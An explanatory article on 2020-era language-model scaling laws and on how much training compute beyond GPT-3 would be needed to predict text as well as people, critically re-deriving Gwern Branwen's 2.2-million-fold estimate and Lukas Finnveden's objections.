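# Scaling laws and the training compute needed to predict text as well as people do

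## The question and how text prediction is measured

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. During training, the model makes such predictions over a very large body of writing, and its internal numbers, called parameters, are adjusted to improve later predictions. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that its prediction error lay very close to the trend set by smaller models. People can also predict text by guessing how a partly covered line continues, and an experimenter can score their guesses. The trend therefore raises the question of how much more training computation than GPT-3 a model would need to predict text as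 well as a person does.

Gwern Branwen estimated in a footnote to his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that predicting text as well as people do would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. Lukas Finnveden, then posting as Lanrian, considered the related question of when a scaled-up GPT-3 would come close to the best possible scores on standard language benchmarks. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, also from 2020, he judged this more likely than not after a 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold increase. Checking either estimate requires a measure of how well something predicts text, a way to count compute, and the kind of curve that relates the two.

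### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 reads and predicts tokens, which are chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole word. A procedure called byte-pair encoding builds the list of possible tokens in advance by merging the sequences that occur together most often, so common words usually end up whole and rare ones in pieces. The list has a fixed length, which was 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper from which Finnveden took his scaling law. Spaces and capitals count, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be different tokens.

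For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, to a token. The rule holds up well against real data. The WebText2 collection, on which Kaplan and colleagues trained their models, holds 96 gigabytes of text, 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, which comes to 4.2 bytes a token and 1.4 tokens a word. (In plain English text one character nearly always takes one byte.)

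At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to each of the 50,257 possible next tokens, and these probabilities add up to one. The right answer is the token that came next, so nobody has to label the text, and every position in every document can be used to test the model.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

The score for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this over all tokens:

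L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. One nat is 1.443 bits.

Suppose the text "She put the milk back in" continues with "the garage." Suppose the tokenizer splits the continuation into three tokens ("the", "garage" and the full stop), and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/64 and 1/4. Their scores are 0.69, 4.16 and 1.39 nats, with an average of 2.08 nats. In bits, the scores are 1, 6 and 2, with an average of 3. Most of the loss comes from "garage", presumably because the model gave "fridge" a much higher probability. The probability of "fridge" doesn't directly affect the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If that probability were zero, the loss would be infinite, so a model should give every token at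 least a little probability.

The best possible loss is above zero. A writer could have put the milk in the fridge, the garage or the car, and even a predictor that knew the exact odds would have some loss whichever the writer chose. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats. In the example, a loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, so the three tokens were on average as hard to guess as a pick among eight equally likely options. Perplexity contains the same information as the loss on a different scale, so lowering the loss by a fixed amount divides the perplexity by a fixed factor.

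Bits per character is the total loss in bits divided by the number of characters. The continuation in the example has 12 characters, counting spaces, and a total loss of 9 bits, so its loss is 0.75 bits per character. Most estimates of human prediction use this unit because people guess letters rather than OpenAI's tokens.

The 2020 estimates repeatedly use a loss of about 1.73 nats per token for GPT-3. Branwen calculated this figure by putting GPT-3's compute into the curve fitted to OpenAI's models. At four characters per token, it converts as follows:

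| Unit | How to obtain it | Milk example | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | average of −ln p | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Perplexity | e to the power of the loss in nats | 8 | 5.6 |
| Bits per token | nats × 1.443 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Bits per character | bits per token ÷ 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The last line is the least certain. Using WebText2's ratio of 4.2 bytes per token instead of the round 4 lowers GPT-3's figure from 0.62 to about 0.60.

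These units are easy to confuse, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* mixes them up when it concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2. Branwen compares a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3, but the 3.3 is in bits, because he took the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, and the 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss would be 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25%. Elsewhere he calls the 1.73 a perplexity, which would correspond to a loss of only 0.55 nats. Neither mistake affects his figure of 2.2 million, because the formula behind it treats 1.73 as a loss in nats, but the supposed halving does affect his view of how much a given fall in loss is worth.

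### Why two losses may not be comparable

A model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of English that predates the modern web, and got a perplexity of 20.5. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage and needs the whole passage to do it, the perplexity was 3.0, and it fell to 1.92 when the prompt included some solved examples. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases. A formal or unfamiliar text is harder to predict than one whose ending the author has carefully set up. Comparing a human score on one collection with a model score on another therefore compares the texts as much as the predictors. Branwen found no human score for WebText or the Penn Tree Bank.

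Loss per token and perplexity also depend on the tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer cuts the milk example's 12 characters into six tokens instead of three, and a second model using it gives the whole continuation the same probability, 1 in 512. Both models predict the text equally well, with a total loss of 9 bits. But the second model's loss is 1.5 bits per token instead of 3, and its perplexity is 2.8 instead of 8, because the same total is divided by twice as many tokens.

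The usual remedy is to divide the loss by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts the loss from nats per token to bits per byte by multiplying by the number of tokens, then dividing by the number of bytes and by ln 2 (0.693). *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on a tokenizer that adapts to the text while the model runs, does the equivalent for perplexity by raising the per-token figure to the power of one over the number of bytes per token. This converts GPT-3's perplexity of 5.6 per token to about 1.54 per byte.

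Researchers disagree about how fully this remedy removes the tokenizer's effect. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites several papers that call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer, and lists the claim as a myth. The milk example shows one problem. A model could spell "garage" with a single token or with two shorter ones, and it gives some probability to each spelling, but the standard loss counts only the spelling that the tokenizer produces. The text therefore looks slightly less probable than it is under the model. The discrepancy is probably small for a model that has always seen the same spelling in training.

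*Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a further bias between languages. The same content can take more bytes in one script than in another, so bits per byte can make a model look better at one language than another for reasons unrelated to prediction. This hardly matters for English models tested on English, the case the 2020 estimates cover, but the choice of text has a large effect.

### Counting training compute

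The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers use for decimals. Kaplan and colleagues and Brown and colleagues estimate the total for a training run by the same rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from two steps. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues put attention at usually less than 10% of the total for the models they looked at.

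GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters (175 billion is the rounded figure) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the product of these two numbers by six gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's scaling formulas use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 operations a second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a single machine of that speed.

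The tokens in the rule are tokens processed, including repeats. GPT-3's training data contained about 500 billion tokens of text, most of it from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues sampled more heavily from the parts they considered better, so the model processed English Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens 3.4 times and WebText2 nearly three times, but less than half of the Common Crawl portion.

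They also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens each. Because the number of tokens stayed fixed, compute rose only with model size, from 2.6 to 3,640 petaflop/s-days. This made it convenient to compare sizes, but it isn't the way to reach a given loss with the least compute, so Finnveden had to correct for it.

Multiplying each forecast by GPT-3's total compute gives about 7 × 10^29 FLOP for Branwen's factor of 2.2 million and between 3 × 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP for Finnveden's range. The rule does not determine how to divide such an increase between parameters and tokens. A millionfold rise in compute could mean a thousand times as many of each, or a hundred thousand times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and these would not give the same loss.

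### Power laws

The curves that tie loss to compute are, to a good approximation, power laws. A power law has the form

L = a × C^(−b)

where C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Multiplying C by some factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute is about 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and so cuts it by 11%. Going from one unit of compute to ten buys the same 11% as going from a million to ten million.

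Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

log L = log a − b × log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On a chart whose two axes both advance by equal ratios rather than equal amounts, power-law data fall on such a line, and a researcher can check the fit with a ruler. The same chart makes extrapolation look tamer than it is. A millionfold increase in compute covers only six gridlines, and the line runs on across them as smoothly as it did through the data.

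With an exponent this small, modest improvements in loss require enormous amounts of compute. Halving the loss multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/b), which for b = 0.05 is 2^20, or about a million. This factor is very sensitive to b. It is about 100,000 for b = 0.06 and 34 million for b = 0.04, a more than 300-fold difference between two slopes that would be hard to tell apart on a chart.

A pure power law cannot hold indefinitely, because with enough compute it would predict a loss lower than a perfect predictor's, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but said that one must come eventually. If it comes before human level, every compute multiple calculated from the straight line on a log-log plot is too low.

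## The 2020 scaling laws for loss and compute

The exponent of about 0.05 comes from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted formulas to the losses. One formula relates loss to training compute, and the compute multiples are based on it. Two others relate loss to the number of parameters and to the amount of text, and help explain why the compute exponent is so small.

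### What Kaplan and colleagues trained

Nearly all the models were Transformers, the neural-network design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also use. They were trained on WebText2, which contains text from web pages whose links on Reddit had earned a minimum score from other users. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of its 22.9 billion tokens as a test set. The loss in their formulas is the loss on that test set, averaged over passages of 1,024 tokens.

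The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2. These counts leave out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The amount of training text ranged from 22 million tokens to nearly all of WebText2. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens, almost six passes through the whole collection. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a standard run of the largest model took about 14 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640, about 270 times as much.

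The arrangement of a model's parameters made surprisingly little difference to its loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The formulas therefore describe Transformers trained in a particular way, and a better design could reach the same loss with less compute.

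### The three laws

With N for parameters, D for tokens of training text and C for compute in petaflop/s-days, the fitted laws are:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

These have the same form as L = a × C^(−b), but with the constant moved inside the bracket, where it equals the amount at which the predicted loss is exactly 1 nat per token. The third law, for example, predicts a loss of 1 nat at 310 million petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. They expected a change of tokenizer to multiply every loss by the same factor, which would leave the exponents unchanged.

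Each law describes what happens when only one thing is scarce.

| Scarce quantity | Exponent | What the law assumes | Fall in loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | ample text, and training until the loss stops falling | 5.1% |
| Training text | 0.095 | a large model, and training that stops when the test loss stops improving | 6.4% |
| Compute | 0.050 | ample text, and the best model size for the budget | 3.4% |

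For the parameter law, Kaplan and colleagues trained each model on all of WebText2 until it had almost stopped improving. For the data law, they trained a single large model on smaller and smaller portions of WebText2. A large model trained on little text eventually starts to memorize it and gets worse on unseen text, so they stopped each run at its best point. The data law fitted poorly at the smallest sizes, around 20 million tokens.

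The compute law has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to go toward both a larger model and more tokens. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about five times as large on about twice as many tokens. Under the parameter law, a fivefold increase in size cuts the loss by about 11.5%, close to the 11% that the compute law gives for a tenfold increase in compute.

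The C in the compute law is the minimum compute that Kaplan and colleagues calculated would have reached each loss with small batches, rather than the compute their runs used. A model in training adjusts its parameters once after each batch of tokens. Up to a critical batch size, larger batches mean proportionally fewer adjustments and waste little compute. Beyond that size, the extra tokens in each batch add little. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for this because they used one batch size for most of their runs, and it was wastefully large for weak models, since the critical size grows as the loss falls. Training at the critical batch size, their suggested compromise between time and compute, takes twice the minimum.

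Without the correction, the exponent was higher, at 0.057, presumably because the waste was concentrated among the weak models and made progress look faster than it was. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected law for predictions. They also derived a formula for the exponent from their other fits, and they give its value as 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in an appendix. These differences hardly matter for describing their own models.

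### The GPT-3 fit

Brown and colleagues extended the trend with GPT-3, its seven smaller siblings and six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. Their chart shows the loss of each model during training against the compute it had used so far. The curves overlap, and each model has a stretch where it is the best available for the compute. Along the lower edge of the curves runs the line

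L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C again in petaflop/s-days. Using the lower edge partly avoids the inefficiency that Finnveden had to correct for in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, since the small models were better value partway through training than after their full 300 billion tokens.

GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats was measured on a held-out part of its own training mix, from which Brown and colleagues had removed text that duplicated the training data. By weight, the mix was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% WebText2, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. The loss is therefore an average over web pages and books, while the main results of Kaplan and colleagues are for WebText2 alone. They also tested their models on other collections, including books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss fell with model size at nearly the same exponent as on WebText2, but from a different level. The exponent therefore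 seems to vary much less between kinds of English text than the loss itself does.

The GPT-3 result also tests the earlier law, because it lies far outside the range that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Their compute law predicts a loss of about 1.76 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the line fitted by Brown and colleagues gives 1.73. The uncorrected version, with its exponent of 0.057, gives 1.61. The corrected law did well, but some of the closeness must be luck. The two studies used different texts, and GPT-3 was trained on longer passages, of 2,048 tokens. Later tokens in a passage are easier to predict because the model has more context, so longer passages lower the average loss even if nothing else changes.

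The figure of 1.73 is also a point on the power-law line, and GPT-3's measured loss may be a little higher. Brown and colleagues report at most a slight departure from the power law, and later mention a slight bending that one can "perhaps" detect. Branwen, who had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, saw no bend in the same chart, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. This is hard to settle by eye because a loss 2% above the line would be barely distinguishable from one on it. Yet on the line, that loss corresponds to a model with only two-thirds of GPT-3's compute.

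### What so small an exponent means

On the GPT-3 line, 1,000 times the compute cuts the loss by 28%, from 1.73 to 1.24 nats. Halving it, to 0.87, takes about 1.9 million times the compute. Both numbers follow from rearranging the power law. To get from a loss L1 to a lower loss L2, the required compute multiple is

(L1 / L2)^(1/b)

and for b = 0.048 the power 1/b is 20.8. An error of 1% in the ratio of the two losses therefore becomes an error of about 23% in the compute, and an error of 10% becomes a factor of seven. Even the 3% gap between the wide and narrow models, which looked negligible as a difference in loss, corresponds to about 80% more compute.

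The exponent matters even more, because it sets the power. The two OpenAI papers of 2020 contain five values for it:

| Exponent | Origin | Compute multiple that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | Brown and colleagues, line on the GPT-3 chart | 1.9 million |
| 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues, corrected compute law | 1.0 million |
| 0.052 | Kaplan and colleagues, derived, appendix | 620,000 |
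| 0.054 | Kaplan and colleagues, derived, main text | 380,000 |
| 0.057 | Kaplan and colleagues, uncorrected | 190,000 |

The answers span a factor of ten. The last row deserves less weight because its law did so badly on GPT-3, but the first two are both serious candidates, and they differ by almost a factor of two. An exponent printed as 0.048 could be anything from 0.0475 to 0.0485, so rounding alone puts the multiple anywhere between 1.6 and 2.2 million. Any compute multiple of this size, including Branwen's 2.2 million, is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

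The two exponents give similar predictions for small increases in compute but diverge for larger ones. For a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, an exponent of 0.048 predicts a 28% fall in loss and 0.057 predicts 33%. Either is good enough for planning the next model, but their estimates of the compute needed to halve the loss differ by a factor of ten.

### The fitted range and the extrapolated range

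Kaplan and colleagues fitted their compute law over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Brown and colleagues added two more, ending at GPT-3. In 2020, data spanning about ten orders of magnitude therefore supported the law. That is a wide range for an empirical law, and a good reason to trust it for a model somewhat larger than GPT-3.

Branwen's multiple implies a forecast of about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, more than six orders of magnitude past the last data point. Finnveden's multiples of 100,000 to 1,000,000 extend five to six orders of magnitude past it. Nobody had measurements at those scales in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues expected their compute law to fail much earlier, at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, because at that scale it contradicts their data law. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used more than a third of the 10,000 petaflop/s-days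 in their central estimate.

In 2020 no theory explained why loss follows a power law or predicted how far the law would extend. Kaplan and colleagues called the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious", and said that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Power laws fitted their data much better than the other curves they tried, such as logarithms. That is evidence against a markedly different shape within the range they measured, but it doesn't rule out a curve that bends slowly. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear, and adds that explanations developed for other measures of error, such as mean squared error, are difficult to carry over to cross-entropy. The case for extrapolating the law therefore rests mostly on how well it has held so far.

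### Later predictions of larger runs

The best-known addition to that record is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a scaling law to their losses. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the report, the prediction was highly accurate, and the published chart shows GPT-4's loss on the fitted curve.

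This forecast extends much further than the step from the models of Kaplan and colleagues to GPT-3, and OpenAI committed to it before the outcome was known. It shows that loss can be predictable across four orders of magnitude of compute when the training method stays the same. But it supports the 2020 estimates less than it seems to, mainly because the formula was different. The law for GPT-4 was L = a × C^b + c, with b negative. The constant c is an irreducible loss, which the pure power laws of 2020 don't have. A law with this constant predicts a higher loss at very large compute than a pure power law fitted to the same small models, so the forecast's success counts, if anything, slightly against a pure power law.

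Outsiders can't check how much the floor mattered, because the report gives neither the fitted constants nor GPT-4's compute. Its chart sets that compute to 1 and shows every other run as a fraction of it. The test text was also code, and the loss and its floor may both differ between code and English prose. A prediction that looks perfect on a chart of loss may still be imprecise about compute, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. GPT-3's possible bend is hard to judge for the same reason.

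*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published compute exponents, puts the range of compute on the GPT-4 chart at about ten orders of magnitude. If so, the small runs covered about six of them and the forecast extrapolated over the other four. Relative to the range of the data, that is a slightly longer extrapolation than Branwen's, which went six orders of magnitude beyond ten.

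The survey also found that nearly every study that fits a pure power law, with no irreducible loss, gets an exponent close to 0.05. This makes it unlikely that the 2020 value was a quirk of WebText2 or of OpenAI's training methods, and it supports the line within the range that people have trained in. It is weaker evidence for extrapolating the line, because over a limited range a curve that is slowly flattening towards a floor can look like a straight line with a shallow slope. Many studies could therefore agree on 0.05 and all miss the same bend.

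Fits that include a floor have a much larger exponent, about 0.154 in the survey's figure for models of the most efficient size. The larger exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so it doesn't mean that progress is three times as fast. With this exponent, 90 times GPT-3's compute halves that part of the loss. Putting 0.154 into the pure power law by mistake would suggest that the same compute halves the whole loss.

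## Gwern's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3

Gwern Branwen worked out the figure while answering a question on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, wanted to know where a person would fall on the chart of loss against compute for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. He thought he had found the answer in Branwen's essay, which then described GPT-2's level as near-human. In *Where is human level on text prediction*, Kokotajlo asked whether this meant that he himself would predict random internet text about as well as GPT-2 and much worse than GPT-3.

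Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that even 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would probably not reach human level. A footnote to this remark now contains his calculation of how much compute would be needed. From published scores, he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice a person's error, and he calculated the compute it would take to halve that error. He introduces the calculation with the words "If we irresponsibly extrapolate", then gives a price and some dates for the result.

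### The calculation

The argument has four premises:

1. GPT-3's loss on web text is 1.73 nats per token.
2. GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person.
3. "Error" means loss, and the factor of two holds for web text, so a person's loss there is about 0.86.
4. The line that Brown and colleagues fitted continues unchanged for as long as necessary.

If x is the compute multiple, the model's training compute is 3,640x petaflop/s-days, and the line has to pass through 0.86 at that point:

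2.57 × (3,640x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

Dividing both sides by 2.57 gives

(3,640x)^(−0.048) = 0.335

Raising both sides to the power −1/0.048, or about −20.8, removes the exponent:

3,640x ≈ 8.0 × 10^9

Dividing by 3,640 gives

x ≈ 2.2 × 10^6

The total is 8 billion petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. The algebra is right, but more than 300,000 of the 2.2 million comes from rounding the target down to 0.86 from 0.867, which is exactly half of GPT-3's loss.

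The first premise is roughly right, although the 1.73 figure covers GPT-3's whole training mix, not just web text. The fourth is the long extrapolation that the evidence in the scaling-law papers could not confirm. The second and third have the least support.

A loss of 0.86 is a perplexity of 2.4. On this assumption, a person reading a random web page would find each token, on average, about as hard to guess as a pick between two or three equally likely options. That is very good prediction for text that may include a recipe, a football score or somebody's username. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) later suggested that people do not predict this well.

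### Where the factor of two came from

In 2020 there were very few measurements of how well people predict text to compare GPT-3 with. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, has a table of the model's scores and human scores. It lists the human score as "unknown" for the five collections that test prediction of ordinary running text, including the Penn Tree Bank and two sets of Wikipedia articles.

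The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had given a presentation that listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people. Branwen pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the two model scores came from the Penn Tree Bank and the human score from a different dataset, the One Billion Word Benchmark.

*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an account of experiments at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out a worse problem with the 12, which is that nobody in the original study predicted any words. People rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), and the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score for each source of sentences. They fitted a curve relating this score to perplexity for several language models, all much weaker than people, and got the 12 by extending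 the curve well beyond that data to the score of human-written sentences.

Branwen called this figure "highly extrapolated" and saw another reason not to rely on it, since the benchmark shuffles its sentences and a model can't use earlier ones as context. GPT-3 also had no score on the benchmark, because Brown and colleagues dropped it after finding much of it in their training data.

That left LAMBADA, the last-word test. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on it, while GPT-3 had 3.0 with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 1.92 with some (few-shot). OpenAI's table gives "~1–2" for people without a source, and Branwen could not find one. He suspected that OpenAI had inferred the range from the fact that LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word two people had independently guessed correctly.

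If so, the human range is partly a product of how the passages were selected. LAMBADA includes only passages that two testers had already completed correctly. Branwen argued in another discussion that GPT-3's mistakes on LAMBADA were enough to show that it had not matched people, but that comparison leaves out the passages on which people failed.

The zero-shot score is also biased against the model. Nothing in the prompt shows that the answer must be the last word of the sentence, so the model also gives probability to words that would let the sentence continue. Solved examples show what kind of answer is expected, and adding them raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, compared with over 95% for humans in OpenAI's table. Some of the gap between a perplexity of 3.0 and the human range therefore came from the format of the question.

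Branwen thought the factor of two was, if anything, too low, because benchmarks are narrow by design and GPT-3 was probably more than twice as bad as a person across all kinds of text. But the narrowness could just as easily make the factor too high. LAMBADA tests words that depend on following a whole passage, which people are good at. The gap on those words is weak evidence of the gap in ordinary prediction, much of which is guessing sentence structure and word choice, as *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* observes. A model that has read billions of words has a good sense of which of two synonyms is more common.

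### Halving the perplexity and halving the loss

Even if we accept the LAMBADA scores, the gap between GPT-3 and people depends on whether "error" means perplexity or loss. The table below shows GPT-3's figure divided by the human one for three human perplexities.

| Human perplexity | Perplexity ratio, zero-shot | Loss ratio, zero-shot | Perplexity ratio, few-shot | Loss ratio, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
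| 1.1 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In the last row, GPT-3 with solved examples is already slightly better than a person. The most natural way to get a ratio of about two is to compare perplexities, either 3.0 with 1.5, the middle of OpenAI's range, or 1.92 with 1. Branwen believed that people's perplexity on LAMBADA was much closer to 1 than to 2. But a perplexity of 1 means a loss of zero, which makes the ratio of losses infinite. Branwen therefore seems to have based "around twice the absolute error" on perplexity and then applied it to a loss.

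Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so to halve GPT-3's perplexity from 5.6 to 2.8, its loss would have to fall from 1.73 to about 1.04. Branwen didn't make this calculation, but his own equation with 1.04 in place of 0.86 gives about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is roughly one-fiftieth of his estimate. The remark in his main text would still hold, since 1,000 times GPT-3's compute only lowers the loss to 1.24.

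The answer of 40,000 would be right if people's perplexity on web text were half of GPT-3's, but the LAMBADA scores don't establish that. Reading "error" in the second premise as perplexity instead of loss changes the estimate by a factor of about 50. The size of the ratio matters even more, as the next table shows. It uses the same line and takes "error" to mean loss, as Branwen did.

| GPT-3's loss divided by a person's | Human loss (nats per token) | Human loss (bits per character) | Compute multiple |
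|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 1.9 million |
| 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 200 million |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 9 billion |

Branwen thinks the true factor is more than two. If it were 2.5, the compute needed would be about 90 times his estimate.

The estimate could also be far too high. In the main text of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen says that people get down to about 0.7 bits per character. At four characters per token, that is 1.94 nats per token, which is more than twice the footnote's 0.86 and worse than GPT-3's 1.73. On the GPT-3 line, a model reaches a loss of 1.94 with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

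So the same essay implies two amounts of compute for matching people, one 2.2 million times GPT-3's and the other a tenth of GPT-3's. A participant in *Where is human level on text prediction* noticed the conflict after converting GPT-3's loss to 0.62 bits per character. This was below the lowest published estimate he had found for people, so he concluded that GPT-3 was probably already superhuman. Responding to the general claim that GPT-3 was superhuman, Branwen said that people were mixing up text collections, that he had meant only WebText, and that GPT-3 was still well short of people as far as he could tell. But he had no human score for WebText.

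### The two slips in units

In the same footnote, Branwen mislabels the loss of 1.73 as a perplexity. Half of that, 0.86, is not a possible perplexity, because even a predictor that is certain of every token and always right has a perplexity of 1. The wrong word doesn't affect the algebra, but it may help explain why Branwen divided a loss by a factor of two that came from perplexities.

The other mistake was comparing GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats, which made the loss appear to halve when it had fallen by about 25%. Checking against the 2020 scaling laws would have revealed the mistake. The parameter law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.30 nats for a model of GPT-2's size, which matches the corrected figure. The line that Brown and colleagues fitted predicts a 24% fall in loss from the roughly 270-fold increase in compute between a GPT-2-sized model and GPT-3.

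The mistake makes the human level of 0.86 seem closer than it should. If GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, halving it again would take one more step of the kind OpenAI had just taken in little more than a year. It would actually take about two and a half such steps, each multiplying the compute by 270. The mistake also makes the next model seem less promising. Branwen wonders what another 30% improvement would bring if a 50% drop had brought so many new abilities. With matching units, the earlier drop was 25%, so the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a slightly larger relative improvement than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

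### Finnveden's objections

Lukas Finnveden found the extrapolation "pretty weird", in Kokotajlo's paraphrase, and gave three reasons. The first was that Branwen took GPT-3's performance on LAMBADA and assumed it would improve only as fast as general next-word prediction, although LAMBADA loss was falling much faster.

The published scores support Branwen's claim about the speed. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, zero-shot perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 8.6 to 3.0, so the loss fell from 2.15 to 1.10 nats. That is a drop of 49%, against 25% for general text. GPT-3 therefore nearly halved the loss on LAMBADA, though Branwen was referring to a different loss. If that drop came from using 270 times the compute, the exponent for LAMBADA is about 0.12 instead of 0.048, and halving the loss once more would take roughly 300 times GPT-3's compute.

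A slope estimated from only two points is crude. The models also had different training data, and Brown and colleagues found that a significant minority of LAMBADA's passages seemed to be in GPT-3's, although their analysis suggested that this had a negligible effect on the score. The slope also can't stay this steep forever. But these problems can't account for the whole difference between 300 and 2 million.

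However, Finnveden's description of the method isn't quite fair, because Branwen started from the general loss of 1.73 and took only the factor of two from LAMBADA. The resulting estimate still doesn't describe either task. It uses the slow rate of improvement on general text, which is wrong for LAMBADA, and a factor of two based on human performance on LAMBADA, which has no basis for general text.

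Finnveden's second objection was that Branwen did not allow for the law changing at larger scale. Kaplan and colleagues had expected it to change at only about three times GPT-3's compute, where their compute and data laws conflict. Beyond that crossover, more of any extra compute has to go toward processing more text, and the loss falls more slowly. Branwen knew about the crossover, and in his main text he imagines the curve continuing for two or three more orders of magnitude "before crossing over and hitting harder diminishing returns". But his footnote extends the same curve by more than six. If the law changes where either Kaplan's team or Branwen expected, 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute is too little to reach a loss of 0.86. Correcting for this objection would therefore raise the estimate, while correcting for the first would lower it.

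The third objection was that OpenAI's human score had no source, as Branwen himself had said in his footnote.

Finnveden offered a replacement summary. If progress continued as it had so far, about 10^27 FLOP (about 3,200 times GPT-3's compute) might bring errors on the benchmarks most similar to next-word prediction down to the level of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. If progress on those benchmarks slowed to the rate of general word prediction, he expected errors on LAMBADA to reach that level at about 10^30 FLOP (about 3.2 million times GPT-3's compute).

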